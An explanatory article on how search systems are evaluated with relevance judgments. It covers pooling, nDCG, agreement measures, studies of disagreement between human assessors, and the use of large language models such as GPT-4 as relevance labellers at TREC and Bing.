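# Large language models as relevance assessors and what happens to human disagreement

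## How search systems are tested with relevance judgments

Information retrieval is the study of how a search system should find the documents that answer a query and rank them from best to worst. Researchers compare systems using relevance judgments, which are labels that rate how well a document answers a query. Whoever assigns the labels is called the assessor. For most of the field's history assessors were people, but since 2023 large language models (LLMs) have produced many of the labels, both in company search teams and in the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly evaluation that the US standards institute NIST organises. People often label the same document differently for the same query. It is much less clear whether an LLM's labels vary in the same way or settle on one typical answer, and the evidence on that point depends on a testing procedure much older than the models.

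### Test collections and pooling

The procedure goes back to experiments that Cyril Cleverdon ran at Cranfield in the 1960s. A researcher fixes a set of documents and a set of queries, has someone judge which documents answer which queries, and scores systems against those judgments. The documents, queries and judgments together make up a test collection, which any team can then use to test a new system without collecting new judgments.

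For the earliest collections, people judged every document for every query, as *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (2022) recounts. Nobody can do that with millions of documents, so TREC introduced pooling. Each team runs its system on all the queries and submits the ranked results, called a run. For each query, the organisers merge the top documents from the runs, remove duplicates, and give this pool to the assessor. *IR System Evaluation using Nugget-based Test Collections* gives TREC's classic pool depth as 100 documents per run. *NeuCLIRBench* (2025), a collection in several languages, used a depth of at least 20, the cutoff for its main measure.

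Documents outside the pool count as not relevant. This shortcut works because relevant documents tend to appear in many runs. In TREC-8, the 1999 edition, a relevant document appeared in 11 runs on average and a non-relevant one in 3, according to *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* by the NIST researcher Soboroff (2024). Pooling could still underrate a later system that finds relevant documents all the pooled systems missed. *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* tested TREC-8 for this problem with much newer neural systems and found that the old judgments could still be used to evaluate them fairly.

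TREC's 2019 Deep Learning track illustrates these steps (a track is one search task within a year's TREC). *Overview of the TREC 2019 deep learning track* (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2020) reports that the passage half of the track had 8.8 million short passages and 200 queries, and that eleven groups submitted 37 runs. NIST chose 52 of the queries for judging and pooled the top ten passages from every run. One assessor per query graded the pool. Software trained on the grades so far then picked more passages that looked likely to be relevant, and the assessor graded those too, until relevant passages made up a small enough share of those judged. Nine queries were dropped because they had either almost no relevant passages or too many to find them all. The assessors graded 9,260 passages for the remaining 43 queries, between 132 and 582 per query.

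They used four grades:

- 3, perfectly relevant: the whole passage is about the query and holds the exact answer.
- 2, highly relevant: there is some answer, but it is unclear or buried in other material.
- 1, related: the passage is on the topic but gives no answer.
- 0, irrelevant: the passage has nothing to do with the query.

Whether a document counts as relevant depends on how the grades are worded and where the cutoff is set, and both vary between collections. For measures that need a yes or no, the track counted grades of 2 and 3 as relevant. In the other half of the track, where assessors graded whole documents, a 1 was enough. The assessors of *NeuCLIRTech* (2026), a collection of technical abstracts, gave an abstract 3 points if they would definitely read the paper when writing up related work, 1 point if they might get round to it, and 0 if they probably would not.

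Collections also differ in how much the assessor knows about the query. A traditional TREC query is a "topic" with a short title, a one-sentence description and a paragraph on what counts as relevant. The survey *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) reprints a 2004 topic titled "Black Bear Attacks", for which scientific speculation about why bears attack counts as relevant. The person who wrote the topic normally also judges the documents. The Deep Learning track instead took bare queries from the logs of Microsoft's search engine Bing, so its assessors had to guess what an unknown searcher had wanted.

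### From grades to a score

With the grades in hand, the organisers need one number per run. The commonest choice for graded labels is normalised discounted cumulative gain, or nDCG, which Järvelin and Kekäläinen (2002) defined in *Cumulated gain-based indicators of IR performance*. They were unhappy that TREC at the time gave a system as much credit for a document with one pertinent sentence as for an excellent one. Their measure rewards high grades more than low ones, and it rewards them more near the top of the list, since users may never get to the bottom. In the form now usual, the discounted gain of the first $k$ results is

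$$\text{DCG@}k = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{g(r_j)}{\log_2(j+1)}$$

where $r_j$ is the grade of the document at rank $j$ and $g$ turns a grade into a gain. The simplest gain is the grade itself. Dividing by the highest DCG that any ordering of the judged documents could reach gives a figure between 0 and 1:

$$\text{nDCG@}k = \frac{\text{DCG@}k}{\text{best possible DCG@}k}$$

Suppose a system returns three documents with grades 2, 0 and 3, in that order, and no other document is relevant. The discounts at ranks 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 1.585 and 2, so the DCG is 2/1 + 0/1.585 + 3/2 = 3.5. The best order, 3, 2, 0, would give a DCG of 3/1 + 2/1.585 + 0/2 = 4.26. The system's nDCG is 3.5/4.26, or 0.82.

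The formula varies between papers. Järvelin and Kekäläinen originally divided the gain by the logarithm of the rank itself and left the first result undiscounted. Many people now use the gain $2^{r} - 1$, which *NeuralNDCG* (2021) gives as typical. With this gain, a grade of 3 is worth 7, a grade of 2 is worth 3, and the example scores 0.73.

The score also depends on who did the grading. An nDCG of 1 means that a system put the documents in the order of one assessor's grades. If a second assessor gave the third document a 1 where the first gave a 3, the same list would score 0.95 (with the simple gain), because its order would be nearly the best possible under the second assessor's grades.

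A run's final score is its average over all queries. In the 2019 passage task, average nDCG@10 (nDCG over the first ten results) ranged from 0.45 to 0.76, and the best two runs, both from the same team, differed by 0.0013.

### How closely two assessors agree

Researchers measure agreement between two assessors by having both judge the same passages and counting the matching judgments. For example, assessors A and B might each sort the same 100 passages into relevant and not relevant.

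| | B: relevant | B: not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: relevant | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| A: not relevant | 15 | 60 | 75 |
| Total | 35 | 65 | 100 |

They gave the same label to 80 passages, so raw agreement is 0.80. That flatters them, since two people who labelled at random would also agree quite often. If A said "relevant" at random a quarter of the time and B 35% of the time, both would say it for 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.0875 of the passages, and both would say "not relevant" for 0.75 × 0.65 = 0.4875. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.575. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining room that the two assessors actually filled:

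$$\kappa = \frac{0.80 - 0.575}{1 - 0.575} \approx 0.53$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance, handles more than two assessors and missing labels, and it can treat labels of 3 and 2 as a smaller disagreement than labels of 3 and 0.

Studies of search often also report overlap, which is the number of passages that both assessors call relevant divided by the number that at least one of them does. Here it is 20/40, or 0.50. Overlap ignores the 60 passages that both rejected, which is useful because easy rejections are so common in search. If 900 obviously irrelevant passages were added to the table and both A and B rejected them all, raw agreement would rise to 0.98 and kappa to 0.66, even though A and B would still disagree about the same 20 passages. Overlap would stay at 0.50. Kappas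 from two collections are therefore hard to compare without knowing how many obviously irrelevant passages each pool held. Kappas computed on four grades are also hard to compare with kappas computed on two.

### How closely two rankings of systems agree

Most people who use a test collection care less about single labels than about which system is better. They can score all the runs with A's labels, score them again with B's, and compare the two orders. The usual measure is Kendall's tau. If there are no ties,

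$$\tau = 1 - 2 \times \frac{\text{pairs of systems ordered differently}}{\text{all pairs of systems}}$$

Four systems make six pairs. If A's labels rank them W, X, Y, Z and B's labels rank them W, Y, X, Z, only X and Y change order, so tau is 1 − 2 × 1/6, or 0.67. Tau is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed orders. The 37 runs of the 2019 passage task make 666 pairs, so a tau of 0.90 would mean the two sets of labels put about 33 pairs in opposite orders.

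Human assessors often disagree about documents yet produce much the same ranking of systems. When assessor B grades a passage lower than assessor A did, every run that ranked the passage highly scores lower, so the order of those runs may not change. A high tau between the two rankings is therefore weak evidence that the assessors labelled alike.

A high tau can also be weak evidence about the systems. Craswell and colleagues warn that TREC submissions usually include some very good runs and some very poor ones, which raise tau because they fall in the same order whatever the labels. They therefore also report the largest drop in rank for any single run. Plain tau also doesn't depend on where in the ranking a swap happens. In the example with four systems, it would still have been 0.67 if the first and second systems had changed places, the swap that matters most to somebody looking for the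 best system. Soboroff mentions variants of tau that give the top of the ranking more weight.

### Judging costs and the LLM judge

People have to read and judge the documents in the pool. For the 50 queries of TREC-8's main task, 129 systems produced more than 86,000 documents to judge. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues, 2023) reports that this took over 700 hours and cost about USD 15,000. Each document took only about half a minute and 17 cents, but there were a great many of them. Soboroff says one TREC track usually takes six contractors two to four weeks, and NIST has to train and supervise them and write the software they use. Few research groups could do this for their own collections.

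An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to give relevance judgments. The prompt contains the query, the passage and usually the definitions of the grades, and the model replies with one grade. Faggioli and colleagues tried this alternative to human assessors in early 2023. In one trial, they gave the model a single sentence of instruction followed by the question and the passage. For TREC-8, they told the model that it was an expert assessor, included TREC's condition for relevance, and asked for a yes or a no. When they re-judged the whole passage pool of the 2021 Deep Learning track, they included five graded examples in the prompt and asked for one of four grades. UMBRELA, the open-source judge that TREC used in 2024, works on the same principle. The model's grades go into the same kind of file as human grades, and search systems are scored in the same way.

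Redoing the 2021 pool's 10,828 judgments with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 cost USD 111.90, about one cent each. Faggioli and colleagues compared this with an earlier project of similar scope, which paid 25 cents per label to people who had a page of instructions and no training. At that rate, the 2021 pool would have cost about USD 2,700.

In these trials, Faggioli and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 at temperature 0. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each next word, and at 0 it always takes the most probable one. Repeating a prompt therefore produces practically the same grade each time. As a result, the model gives each passage a single grade, even when people would disagree about it.

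### One label per document

The human files hold only one grade per passage as well. TREC normally assigns each query to a single assessor. Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) explain in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* that this saves money, and that several studies had found system rankings to be reliable with only one assessor. In *NeuCLIRBench*, up to three people worked on a query, but each graded documents in a different language, so they were not grading the same texts.

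When only one person grades a document, the record doesn't show whether others would have disagreed. Suppose seven in ten assessors would give a passage a 2 and the other three would give it a 0. Those shares are the passage's label distribution, and 2, the most common grade, is its modal label. The published file will contain either a 2 or a 0, depending on which assessor NIST assigned to the query, and a reader can't tell this passage from one that all ten would have given the same grade.

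The gap matters when researchers check an LLM judge against such a file. If the file grades a passage 2 and the model grades it 0, the model may have misread the passage, or it may have given the answer that three people in ten would have given. Kappa falls by the same amount in both cases. A match is also ambiguous, because a model that always returned the most common label would agree with single assessors rather well but miss the minority view of every passage. Separating these possibilities requires paying several people to grade the same passages again, which is expensive, and Parry and colleagues could point to only a few studies that had done it.

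## How much human assessors disagree, and why

When two people judge the same documents for the same query, they usually agree on fewer than half of the documents that either of them calls relevant. Parry and colleagues report that this overlap was 0.30 in Lesk and Salton (1968), 0.49 in Burgin (1992), and 0.36 in the study that later work cites most, *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* by Voorhees (2000). The assessors in all three studies only had to say whether or not a document was relevant.

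### Voorhees's experiments

Voorhees worked at NIST, whose test collections faced the objection that a different assessor would have produced different labels, and perhaps a different top-ranked system. According to NIST slides, the subjectivity of relevance is the most frequently cited problem with test collections, and even the same assessor's judgments change over time.

Her main experiment used TREC-4, the 1995 edition. Each topic's author had already judged its pool. Two other TREC assessors then judged up to 200 documents the author had marked relevant and up to 200 the author had marked not relevant. Fourteen assessors took part, according to NIST. The two extra assessors' judgments had overlaps of 0.42 and 0.49 with the author's.

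Those two figures are probably too high. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* (2012), which re-analysed the data, points out that the extra assessors saw 91% of the documents the topic's author had accepted but only 14% of those the author had rejected, so they had little chance to disagree with the rejections. Extrapolated to the whole pool, the overlaps fall to about 0.30 and 0.35. On these estimates, the author judged 8.2% of the pool relevant. The first extra assessor accepted only about half of those documents, plus another 4.8% of the pool that the author had rejected. The two agreed in rejecting the remaining 87%.

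In a second experiment, on TREC-6, Voorhees compared NIST's labels with those a University of Waterloo team had made while preparing its own run. The overlap was 0.33. The team had judged only documents that its own queries returned near the top, so this figure is not a reliable estimate of overlap across the whole pool.

Voorhees then tested whether these disagreements changed the ranking of systems. TREC-4 now had three sets of labels for each of 48 topics. Choosing one of the three assessors for each topic gives $3^{48}$ possible complete sets of labels, any of which NIST could have published. She scored the TREC-4 runs with many of these sets and compared the resulting rankings. According to a NIST slide, the mean tau was 0.938, so two label sets put about 3% of the pairs of systems in opposite orders on average. (Parry and colleagues give 0.890 for the study as a whole, without a breakdown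 by experiment.) The slide also includes similar results for other queries, other measures, other kinds of assessor, and labels that pooled several people's opinions.

Voorhees inferred from this that systems can safely be compared even though assessors differ substantially. This inference covers only the order of the systems, not their scores.

Averaging over many queries explains part of this stability, since one assessor's odd reading of one query has little weight among 48. People also seem to disagree mostly about documents that matter little for the ranking. For *Crowd vs. Expert* (2018), Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to re-judge 4,991 web pages from TREC's 2014 Web Track, with five workers per page. The workers' majority label matched NIST's yes-or-no label on 80% of the pages, and system rankings based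 on the two sets of labels had a tau of 0.947. The researchers then introduced random errors into NIST's labels on 20% of the pages, the same share on which the workers had differed from NIST. The average tau dropped to 0.882.

### Re-judging the 2019 Deep Learning collection

The older TREC-4 and TREC-6 collections used long news articles, topics with a written description of what the searcher wanted, and yes-or-no judgments. The 2019 Deep Learning track gives assessors more room to differ because it uses short passages, bare queries and four relevance grades. Parry and colleagues repeated Voorhees's procedure on the track's 43 passage queries.

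Eight academics who work on search served as annotators, two per query, and NIST's published labels counted as the third opinion. The annotators re-judged every passage that NIST had graded 1 or higher, plus a sample of 100 passages per annotator that NIST had graded 0, for an average of 1,125 passages each. They had the track's original grade definitions and knew the passages had been judged before, but they didn't see the earlier grades.

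In a pilot on ten queries, annotators couldn't tell whether "dog day afternoon meaning" was about the phrase or the film of that name, and those from outside the United States struggled with American subjects. They also had trouble telling the upper grades apart. They gave the top grade to 11.8% of the passages they judged, while NIST's assessors had given it to 1.5% of the passages for these queries. For the main study, Parry and colleagues let annotators use a search engine to read about a subject before judging.

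Agreement was still low. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two assessors, ranged from 0.17 to 0.28 across the four pairs of annotators when NIST's grades were included. Reducing the four grades to two raised it to between 0.31 and 0.44, so a good part of the disagreement was about the degree of relevance. The annotators also tended to grade lower than NIST, changing many 2s to 1s and many 1s to 0s. But they raised 13% of the 800 passages that NIST had graded 0, mostly to a 1.

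Parry and colleagues report an overlap of 0.15, which is hard to compare with Voorhees's 0.36. The 0.15 counts matches on four grades, and they define overlap as matching judgments divided by all judgments, whereas the overlap described earlier leaves out documents that both assessors reject. With two grades, their overlap is between 0.45 and 0.48.

The new annotators agreed more with each other than with NIST's assessors. On a two-grade scale, Cohen's kappa within a pair ranged from 0.34 to 0.47, compared with 0.28 to 0.31 when NIST's labels were included. The pair with the highest agreement belonged to the group with the lowest agreement when NIST's labels were included. The eight new annotators, all researchers from one field working from the same instructions at the same time, evidently shared some habits that NIST's assessors lacked. Agreement among a few similar people may therefore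 overstate how much people in general agree.

To compare system rankings, Parry and colleagues used Voorhees's method to draw 10,000 label sets, choosing one of the three assessors for each query. The resulting rankings had a mean tau of 0.897 against the ranking from NIST's labels. With only the new annotators' labels, the mean was 0.879, meaning about 6% of system pairs changed order. Parry and colleagues interpret this as confirming Voorhees's result under harder conditions. The results support that interpretation fairly well, though both values are just below 0.9, which Kutlu and colleagues describe as the traditional threshold for a reliable ranking.

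The largest changes in order were among rankers based on LLMs, which either prompt a model such as GPT-4 to order passages or train a smaller model to imitate one that does. Older systems that match words kept their places almost exactly. An LLM-based ranker and another neural ranker sometimes swapped places even when their nDCG scores were far apart. Systems built on GPT-4o fell significantly in rank when they reordered the results of BM25, a standard word-matching method. RankZephyr, a smaller model trained on the output of larger ones, often rose.

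Parry and colleagues suspected that researchers had overfitted their systems to this collection. Hundreds of papers have probably tested on it, and new systems often learn from older ones that did well on it, so the habits of NIST's 2019 assessors could have spread between systems without anyone training directly on their labels. A ranker that had picked up those habits would lose ground when other people judged the results. The findings only partly fit this explanation. For the GPT-4o systems, the researchers' preferred explanation is that these models are sensitive to the order in which they receive the passages, which fits the fact that they held up better when the first-stage results were already good. RankZephyr's training was designed to reduce that sensitivity. Whatever the cause, the overall ranking was stable, but the position of one class of system depended heavily on who did the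 judging.

### A ceiling at the level of human agreement

nDCG scores a system's ranking against one assessor's grades, so even another person would fall short of a perfect 1. Parry and colleagues estimated how well a person would do by treating their new annotators as search systems. They ranked the passages for each query by the annotators' grades and scored the ranking against NIST's labels.

Sorting passages by the mean of the two annotators' grades gave an nDCG@10 of 0.81, compared with 0.79 when sorting by the higher grade and 0.76 by the lower. Parry and colleagues propose 0.81 as a reasonable upper bound for this collection and suggest that a system scoring above it may be overfitting to the labels. The best run of 2019 scored 0.76. By 2025, RankZephyr and RankGPT, which uses GPT-4 models, scored between 0.78 and 0.80 when they started from a good set of candidates, and Parry and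 colleagues knew of no system above 0.81.

The bound of 0.81 is rough, with a margin of about 0.05 on either side, so the best systems and the annotators are statistically indistinguishable. It is also based on only two people per query. Averaging their grades predicted NIST's assessor better than taking the higher or the lower one, and averaging ten people's grades might do better still. A system could then exceed the bound by learning what most people think, without learning anything peculiar to NIST's labels. The bound also applies only to the top of the list. The annotators' first 100 passages contained 86% of the relevant ones, while the strongest systems found under 70% when limited to the same judged passages.

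### Ambiguous queries, mistakes and different standards

These agreement figures don't show why two assessors differed. They may have understood the query differently, one may have made a mistake, or both may have understood the query and the document but wanted different things from the document. In 2012, *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* said that nobody knew how much disagreement came from inattention and how much from different ideas or thresholds of relevance. The cause matters when judging a replacement assessor, because removing mistakes improves a set of labels but removing legitimate differences in interpretation loses information about what searchers want.

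Two annotators read the 2019 query "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy" differently. Dysarthria is a speech disorder caused by poor muscle control. Parry and colleagues asked each annotator to write down what they thought the searcher wanted. One imagined someone who wanted to know how cerebral palsy would affect their sibling in future. The other imagined someone who already knew the medical terms and needed only the link between the two conditions, so a passage had to name specific types of dysarthria that occur with cerebral palsy. The first annotator's grades were spread much like everyone else's, but the second rejected almost everything. Fleiss' kappa for the query, including NIST's grades, was 0.06, close to what random labelling would produce. Both annotators applied their own reading properly, and the query doesn't show which one the searcher intended.

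Annotators sometimes agree on the main point of a query but disagree about which passages deserve partial credit. For "is cdg airport in main paris", both annotators wanted the distance or travel time from the airport to the city, and they had similar requirements for the two highest grades. One gave partial credit to passages about the cost of the journey and other travel details, while the other gave it to any passage that said where the airport was in relation to Paris. Their kappa was 0.08.

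Parry and colleagues also tried giving annotators a written account of what the searcher wanted. They chose three queries, with low, middling and high agreement, and gave half the annotators one account and the other half a different one. In both halves, agreement was still worse on the low-agreement query than on the middling one. They conclude that the wording of the query is the greatest source of disagreement, whatever explanation accompanies it. Three queries are weak evidence for that, and comparing different queries doesn't show how much a written account helps with any given one.

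Mistakes are easiest to recognise when the query has a clear answer. One topic in the 2014 Web Track asked for the website of the Wilson's Disease Association. Kutlu and colleagues report that NIST's assessor accepted as relevant a page that was not the site and did not give its address. Some crowd workers accepted pages that only described the disease. Another worker, who had to find quotations from Sun Tzu, marked a page "Definitely Not Relevant" after copying a suitable quotation from it.

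Some assessors apply stricter standards than others to the same evidence. Kutlu and colleagues had each worker copy out two or three sentences to support their label. For a topic on how to identify a Norway spruce, four workers chose the same sentences about the tree's height, trunk and shoots, but two called the page definitely relevant, one probably relevant and one probably not relevant. When another topic asked for the lyrics of a television theme song, NIST's assessor rejected a page with the first four lines, which Kutlu and colleagues would have accepted. Groups of assessors can also differ in this way. Sormunen had 38 topics from TREC-7 and TREC-8 re-judged in 2002 and found that TREC's assessors had accepted many documents that his own considered only marginally relevant.

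An assessor's standard can also drift. In a side experiment by Kutlu and colleagues with 370 pages, majority labels from workers who finished one topic before starting the next matched NIST's on 78% of the pages, compared with 67% for workers who received topics in random order. Several workers in the random-order group were too generous, apparently because they never saw enough pages on one topic to settle on a threshold.

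### Who decides what counts as a mistake

Kutlu and colleagues made the most direct attempt to measure how common each cause is. They took 200 pages on which most of the crowd had disagreed with NIST. Two of the researchers judged each page without seeing anyone else's label. They then looked at the labels, decided how strongly they agreed or disagreed with NIST, and met to settle their differences. The work took about 30 hours.

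They sided with NIST on 51.5% of the pages. On 21.5%, they thought NIST's assessor had made an error. On 20%, they attributed their disagreement to subjective considerations, mostly a different threshold for how much relevant material a page needs. The remaining 7% involved ambiguous topics and technical faults, such as missing pictures.

The 21.5% is a share of the disputed pages, which were a fifth of the pages the crowd re-judged. Perceived errors by NIST are therefore roughly 4% of the whole set, not counting any that the crowd repeated. Each Web Track topic had a one-sentence description, which the Deep Learning queries lacked, so the low share for ambiguity does not contradict Parry and colleagues, who ranked ambiguity first.

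These shares depend a good deal on the judgment of the two people who did the sorting. They called a label an error when they strongly disagreed with it and saw clear evidence in the page, and a difference of standard when they could see the other side. When several causes were possible, they chose the likeliest. They acknowledge that they knew each topic only from NIST's written description and could make mistakes themselves. They could also read the crowd's supporting sentences but had nothing similar from NIST. They blamed error for 37% of the individual crowd labels and differing standards for only 6%. Careless work and spam explain some of that gap, but it is also easier to imagine a good reason for a label when no bad reason has been written down for it.

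Some disagreements would have been classified differently under another rule. The Web Track's instructions said that a page that only links to the answer is not relevant, but NIST's assessor accepted a page that only linked to the lyrics of "Feliz Navidad". Kutlu and colleagues classified such cases, 7% of the sample, as different perceptions of relevance. Judging them by the written instructions would have made them errors and raised the error share to nearly 29%. Grossman and Cormack did use written guidelines as the standard when they re-examined disputed judgments from TREC's Legal Track in 2011, and they attributed the great majority to plain failures to follow those guidelines. As *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* notes, participants in that track had appealed only against judgments they thought were indisputably wrong, so a high share of errors was to be expected.

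The original assessors can also review disagreements themselves, instead of leaving an outsider to sort them. Sakai, Tao and colleagues could do this in *On the Ordering of Pooled Web Pages, Gold Assessments, and Bronze Assessments* (2023) because they had written the 50 topics of a web search collection and judged all 10,333 pages in its pools. A group of students and a group of professional labellers judged the same pages. The researchers went back to 218 pages that they had rejected but both outside assessors had called relevant, with at least one assessor calling the page highly relevant, and changed their minds about 46.8% of them.

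In many of their notes on these pages, the researchers admitted that they had missed something. Other notes described a borderline call, such as whether a page of chicken recipes counts as chicken breast recipes. So even here, a changed label can mean that the researcher corrected a mistake or applied a looser standard. The share of labels they changed also varied widely. One researcher changed 2 labels out of 15, another changed 28 out of 93, and a third changed all 4.

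The test was not blind, since the researchers knew that other people had accepted every page. They also had only about ten pages per topic to consider, compared with more than 200 originally. Both conditions made them more likely to judge a page relevant. They re-examined only pages they had rejected, so the study can't show how often they would have changed a relevant label to not relevant. It does establish that the person who wrote the topic, whom the field treats as the authority on it, misses relevant pages that others find.

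### When the ranking of systems does change

Voorhees's result depends on assessors' disagreements not consistently favoring particular systems. If an assessor misjudges the same kind of document on every query, and some systems return more of that kind than others, averaging over more queries won't remove the bias. Several studies have found assessors who could not safely replace the original ones.

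Bailey and colleagues (2008) divided assessors into gold, who wrote the topic, silver, who know the task but didn't write the topic, and bronze, who neither wrote the topic nor know the task. Using data from TREC's 2007 Enterprise track, they concluded that bronze assessors may be a poor substitute for gold ones because of their "unfamiliarity with task and topic context", as Sakai and colleagues recount. Kinney and colleagues (2008) found that people without specialist knowledge made enough errors on specialist queries to affect the evaluation of systems. These findings narrow Voorhees's claim, because her TREC-4 assessors were all experienced and had a written account of each topic. People without that experience or a written account may disagree in ways that change the ranking of systems.

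The direction of assessors' mistakes also matters. Carterette and Soboroff (2010) simulated assessors with different error rates. According to *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth*, system rankings stayed stable with conservative assessors, who are reluctant to call a document relevant, but broke down with liberal ones, who accept too much. This is probably because most documents in a pool are not relevant. In the TREC-4 pools, only about 8 in every 100 were. Wrongly rejecting a tenth of the relevant documents removes fewer than one of those 8, while wrongly accepting a tenth of the others adds about 9, so that more than half of the documents labelled relevant are not. Systems that happen to return many of those 9 then score higher than they should.

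Sakai and colleagues found a large difference between their two groups of bronze assessors, professional labellers and students. They split 25 topics into halves, ranked 18 runs on each half, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. With nDCG, the mean tau was 0.49 for the professionals' judgments, 0.42 for the topic authors' own and 0.27 for the students'. On two other measures that put more weight on the first few results, the students' figure fell to about −0.11, so the ranking from one half of the topics was no use for predicting the ranking from the other. All of these values are low because each half has only about a dozen topics. The professionals still matched or beat the people who wrote the topics. They also spent an average of 41 seconds on each page, about twice as long as the students. Sakai and colleagues concluded that training and motivation probably matter more than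 whether an assessor wrote the topic.

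## Language-model labels in commercial search

Web search companies need labels for far more queries than a TREC track covers. For years, Microsoft's Bing bought most of its labels from crowd workers, who had to guess what the searcher wanted. Since late 2022, Bing has used LLMs, together with expert human labellers, for most of the measurements it makes without live users. *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, 2024) describes the method, which had been circulating since 2023.

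### Searchers' feedback as the standard at Bing

The method starts with people who rate the results of their own searches. Microsoft employees and contractors do this during their normal work, and members of the public also send feedback. They tag each result good, neutral or bad at or near the time of the search, while viewing the whole results page. Each record contains the query, a description of what the person needed, details such as date and location, and at least two results. Microsoft staff may review the tags before a record enters the collection.

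The tags are used to form pairs of results. If a searcher tagged one page good and another bad, a labeller gets that pair right by scoring the good one higher. At the time of the experiments, the collection held about 2.5 million pairs, in about ten languages and from about fifty countries. Bing's team tests combinations of models and prompts on these pairs, then labels at scale with the one that agrees with the searchers most often.

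Every week, trained assessors relabel a sample of items the model recently labeled, and specialists investigate any change in how often or in what way the two sets of labels differ. Large changes are rare, and the specialists side with the model about as often as with the assessors. The model also regularly relabels a fixed set of queries, and those labels should not change from one day to the next.

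Since the standard comes from searchers, Bing can hold human labellers to it as well:

| Labeller | Accuracy, relative to typical crowd workers | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Typical crowd workers, with minimal training | baseline | 1 |
| Best crowd workers, trained and closely supervised | +19% | 5 |
| Employees, mainly scientists and engineers working on search metrics | +24% | 8 |
| LLM (GPT-4) | +28% | 1/20 |

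The LLM's lead over typical crowd workers is large, but its lead over employees is much less certain because Thomas and colleagues give neither absolute accuracies nor margins of error for that comparison. The LLM's figure also comes from the prompt that did best in a series of private experiments, whereas the employees weren't selected for doing well on this kind of test. The labels were still useful in practice. When Bing retrained parts of its ranker on them and changed nothing else, relevance improved by about as much as it normally did in six months.

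### The prompt and the effect of changing it

Bing's prompts and data are private, but Thomas and colleagues ran a similar experiment on a public collection, TREC-Robust from 2004. They drew 1,000 documents that TREC's assessors had graded highly relevant, 1,000 relevant and 1,000 not relevant, and used an in-house version of GPT-4 at temperature 0 to label them. UMBRELA is an open-source reproduction of Bing's approach.

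The prompt begins with definitions of three grades and an instruction to imagine writing a report on the topic. A page gets a 2 if it is mainly about the topic or contains vital information, a 1 if the report could use anything in it, and otherwise a 0. The query and the page's text follow. The final instructions are to consider the intent behind the search before deciding on a score, and then to return scores without any reasoning. Five other elements could each be included or left out, giving 32 prompts.

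| Optional element | Average change in kappa |
|---|---|
| Role: "You are a search quality rater" | −0.04 |
| Description: the topic's short statement of what the query means | +0.01 |
| Narrative: the topic's account of which documents count | +0.06 |
| Aspects: separate scores for topical match and trustworthiness before the overall score | +0.21 |
| Multiple judges: scores from five imagined raters, averaged | −0.13 |

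Agreement with TREC's assessors on a two-grade scale ranged from a kappa of 0.20, for the prompt with the role and multiple judges, to 0.64, for the prompt with description, narrative and aspects. Thomas and colleagues calculated a kappa of 0.52 between two groups of trained assessors in a 1998 study of another TREC collection. In a 2017 study that re-judged 120 TREC-Robust documents, the kappa against TREC's assessors was between 0.24 and 0.52 for crowd workers and 0.58 for people in a supervised lab. The best prompts therefore agreed with TREC's assessors roughly as well as other people do. Thomas and colleagues suspect that the aspects helped because they made the model work in steps, and that other aspects might have worked equally well.

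The imagined raters are the part of the prompt most relevant to human disagreement, and they lowered the model's agreement with the TREC-Robust labels. The researchers had hoped that averaging several opinions would reduce noise, as it does with people. But the model wrote all five scores in a single reply, so they weren't independent, and the analysis used only their mean. TREC-Robust also has only one assessor's label per document, so the lower kappa doesn't show whether the five scores varied as real people's would.

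Small changes in wording also mattered. The researchers rewrote the best prompt in 42 ways without changing its design, and kappa ranged from 0.50 to 0.72, a spread about as wide as that across groups of people in the earlier studies. One version that scored 0.72 had replaced the careful grade definitions with "no match", "some match" and "great match", and it is unclear why that should help. Picking the best paraphrase was still a safe choice, since in 989 of 1,000 random splits of the data, the one that did best on one half beat the original prompt on the other half.

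### Whether the model was stricter than people

With the best prompt, the model labelled 44% of the sample not relevant, compared with 33% for TREC's assessors. Much of this apparent strictness comes from the sample. Several later LLM judges, by contrast, have been more lenient than people.

TREC's assessors had rejected 68% of the documents that the model rejected and accepted 94% of those that the model accepted. The model therefore rejected about 21% of the documents that TREC had accepted and accepted about 10% of those that TREC had rejected. Two thirds of the sample was relevant by design, so most disagreements were over documents that TREC had accepted and the model rejected. In TREC's full set of some 311,000 judgments, only about 6% of the documents are relevant. At the same error rates, the model would accept about 14% of the full set, more than twice as many as the assessors did,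 and kappa would fall from 0.64 to about 0.4. These figures are rough because the sample contained a far larger share of highly relevant documents than the full set does, but they suggest that the same model would look lenient on an ordinary pool.

To compare system rankings, Thomas and colleagues used the model to label the judged documents in the top 100 of all 110 runs. The tau between the rankings from the model's labels and TREC's was 0.77 to 0.86, depending on the measure, and the top three runs were the same. They treat the 0.94 that Voorhees found between human assessors as a rough upper bound. They also ordered the 250 queries from hardest to easiest, as engineers do to find where a search engine fails. The tau between the two query orderings was only 0.42 to 0.44. Some reshuffling is inevitable because many queries have almost equal scores, but an engineer working from the model's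 labels would often investigate different queries than one working from TREC's.

### Whose opinion the labels predict

Thomas and colleagues give Bing's searchers the same authority over their queries that TREC's assessors have over the topics they wrote. A third party has to infer what the searcher wanted. Suppose someone types the name of an airline because they want its website. Labellers who think the searcher wants information about the airline will rate the website too low. They may agree closely with each other, and hiring more labellers with the same misunderstanding won't correct the error.

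Thomas, Craswell and colleagues (2026), largely the same Microsoft group, build a general argument on this in *Evaluation Validity in Information Retrieval*. They argue that LLMs, like crowd workers, are third-party judges, so when the two disagree, nobody can say which is wrong without comparing both to the person who had the information need. Bing's claim that its labels are better than human ones rests on this comparison, since the LLM agreed with searchers more often than the human third parties did.

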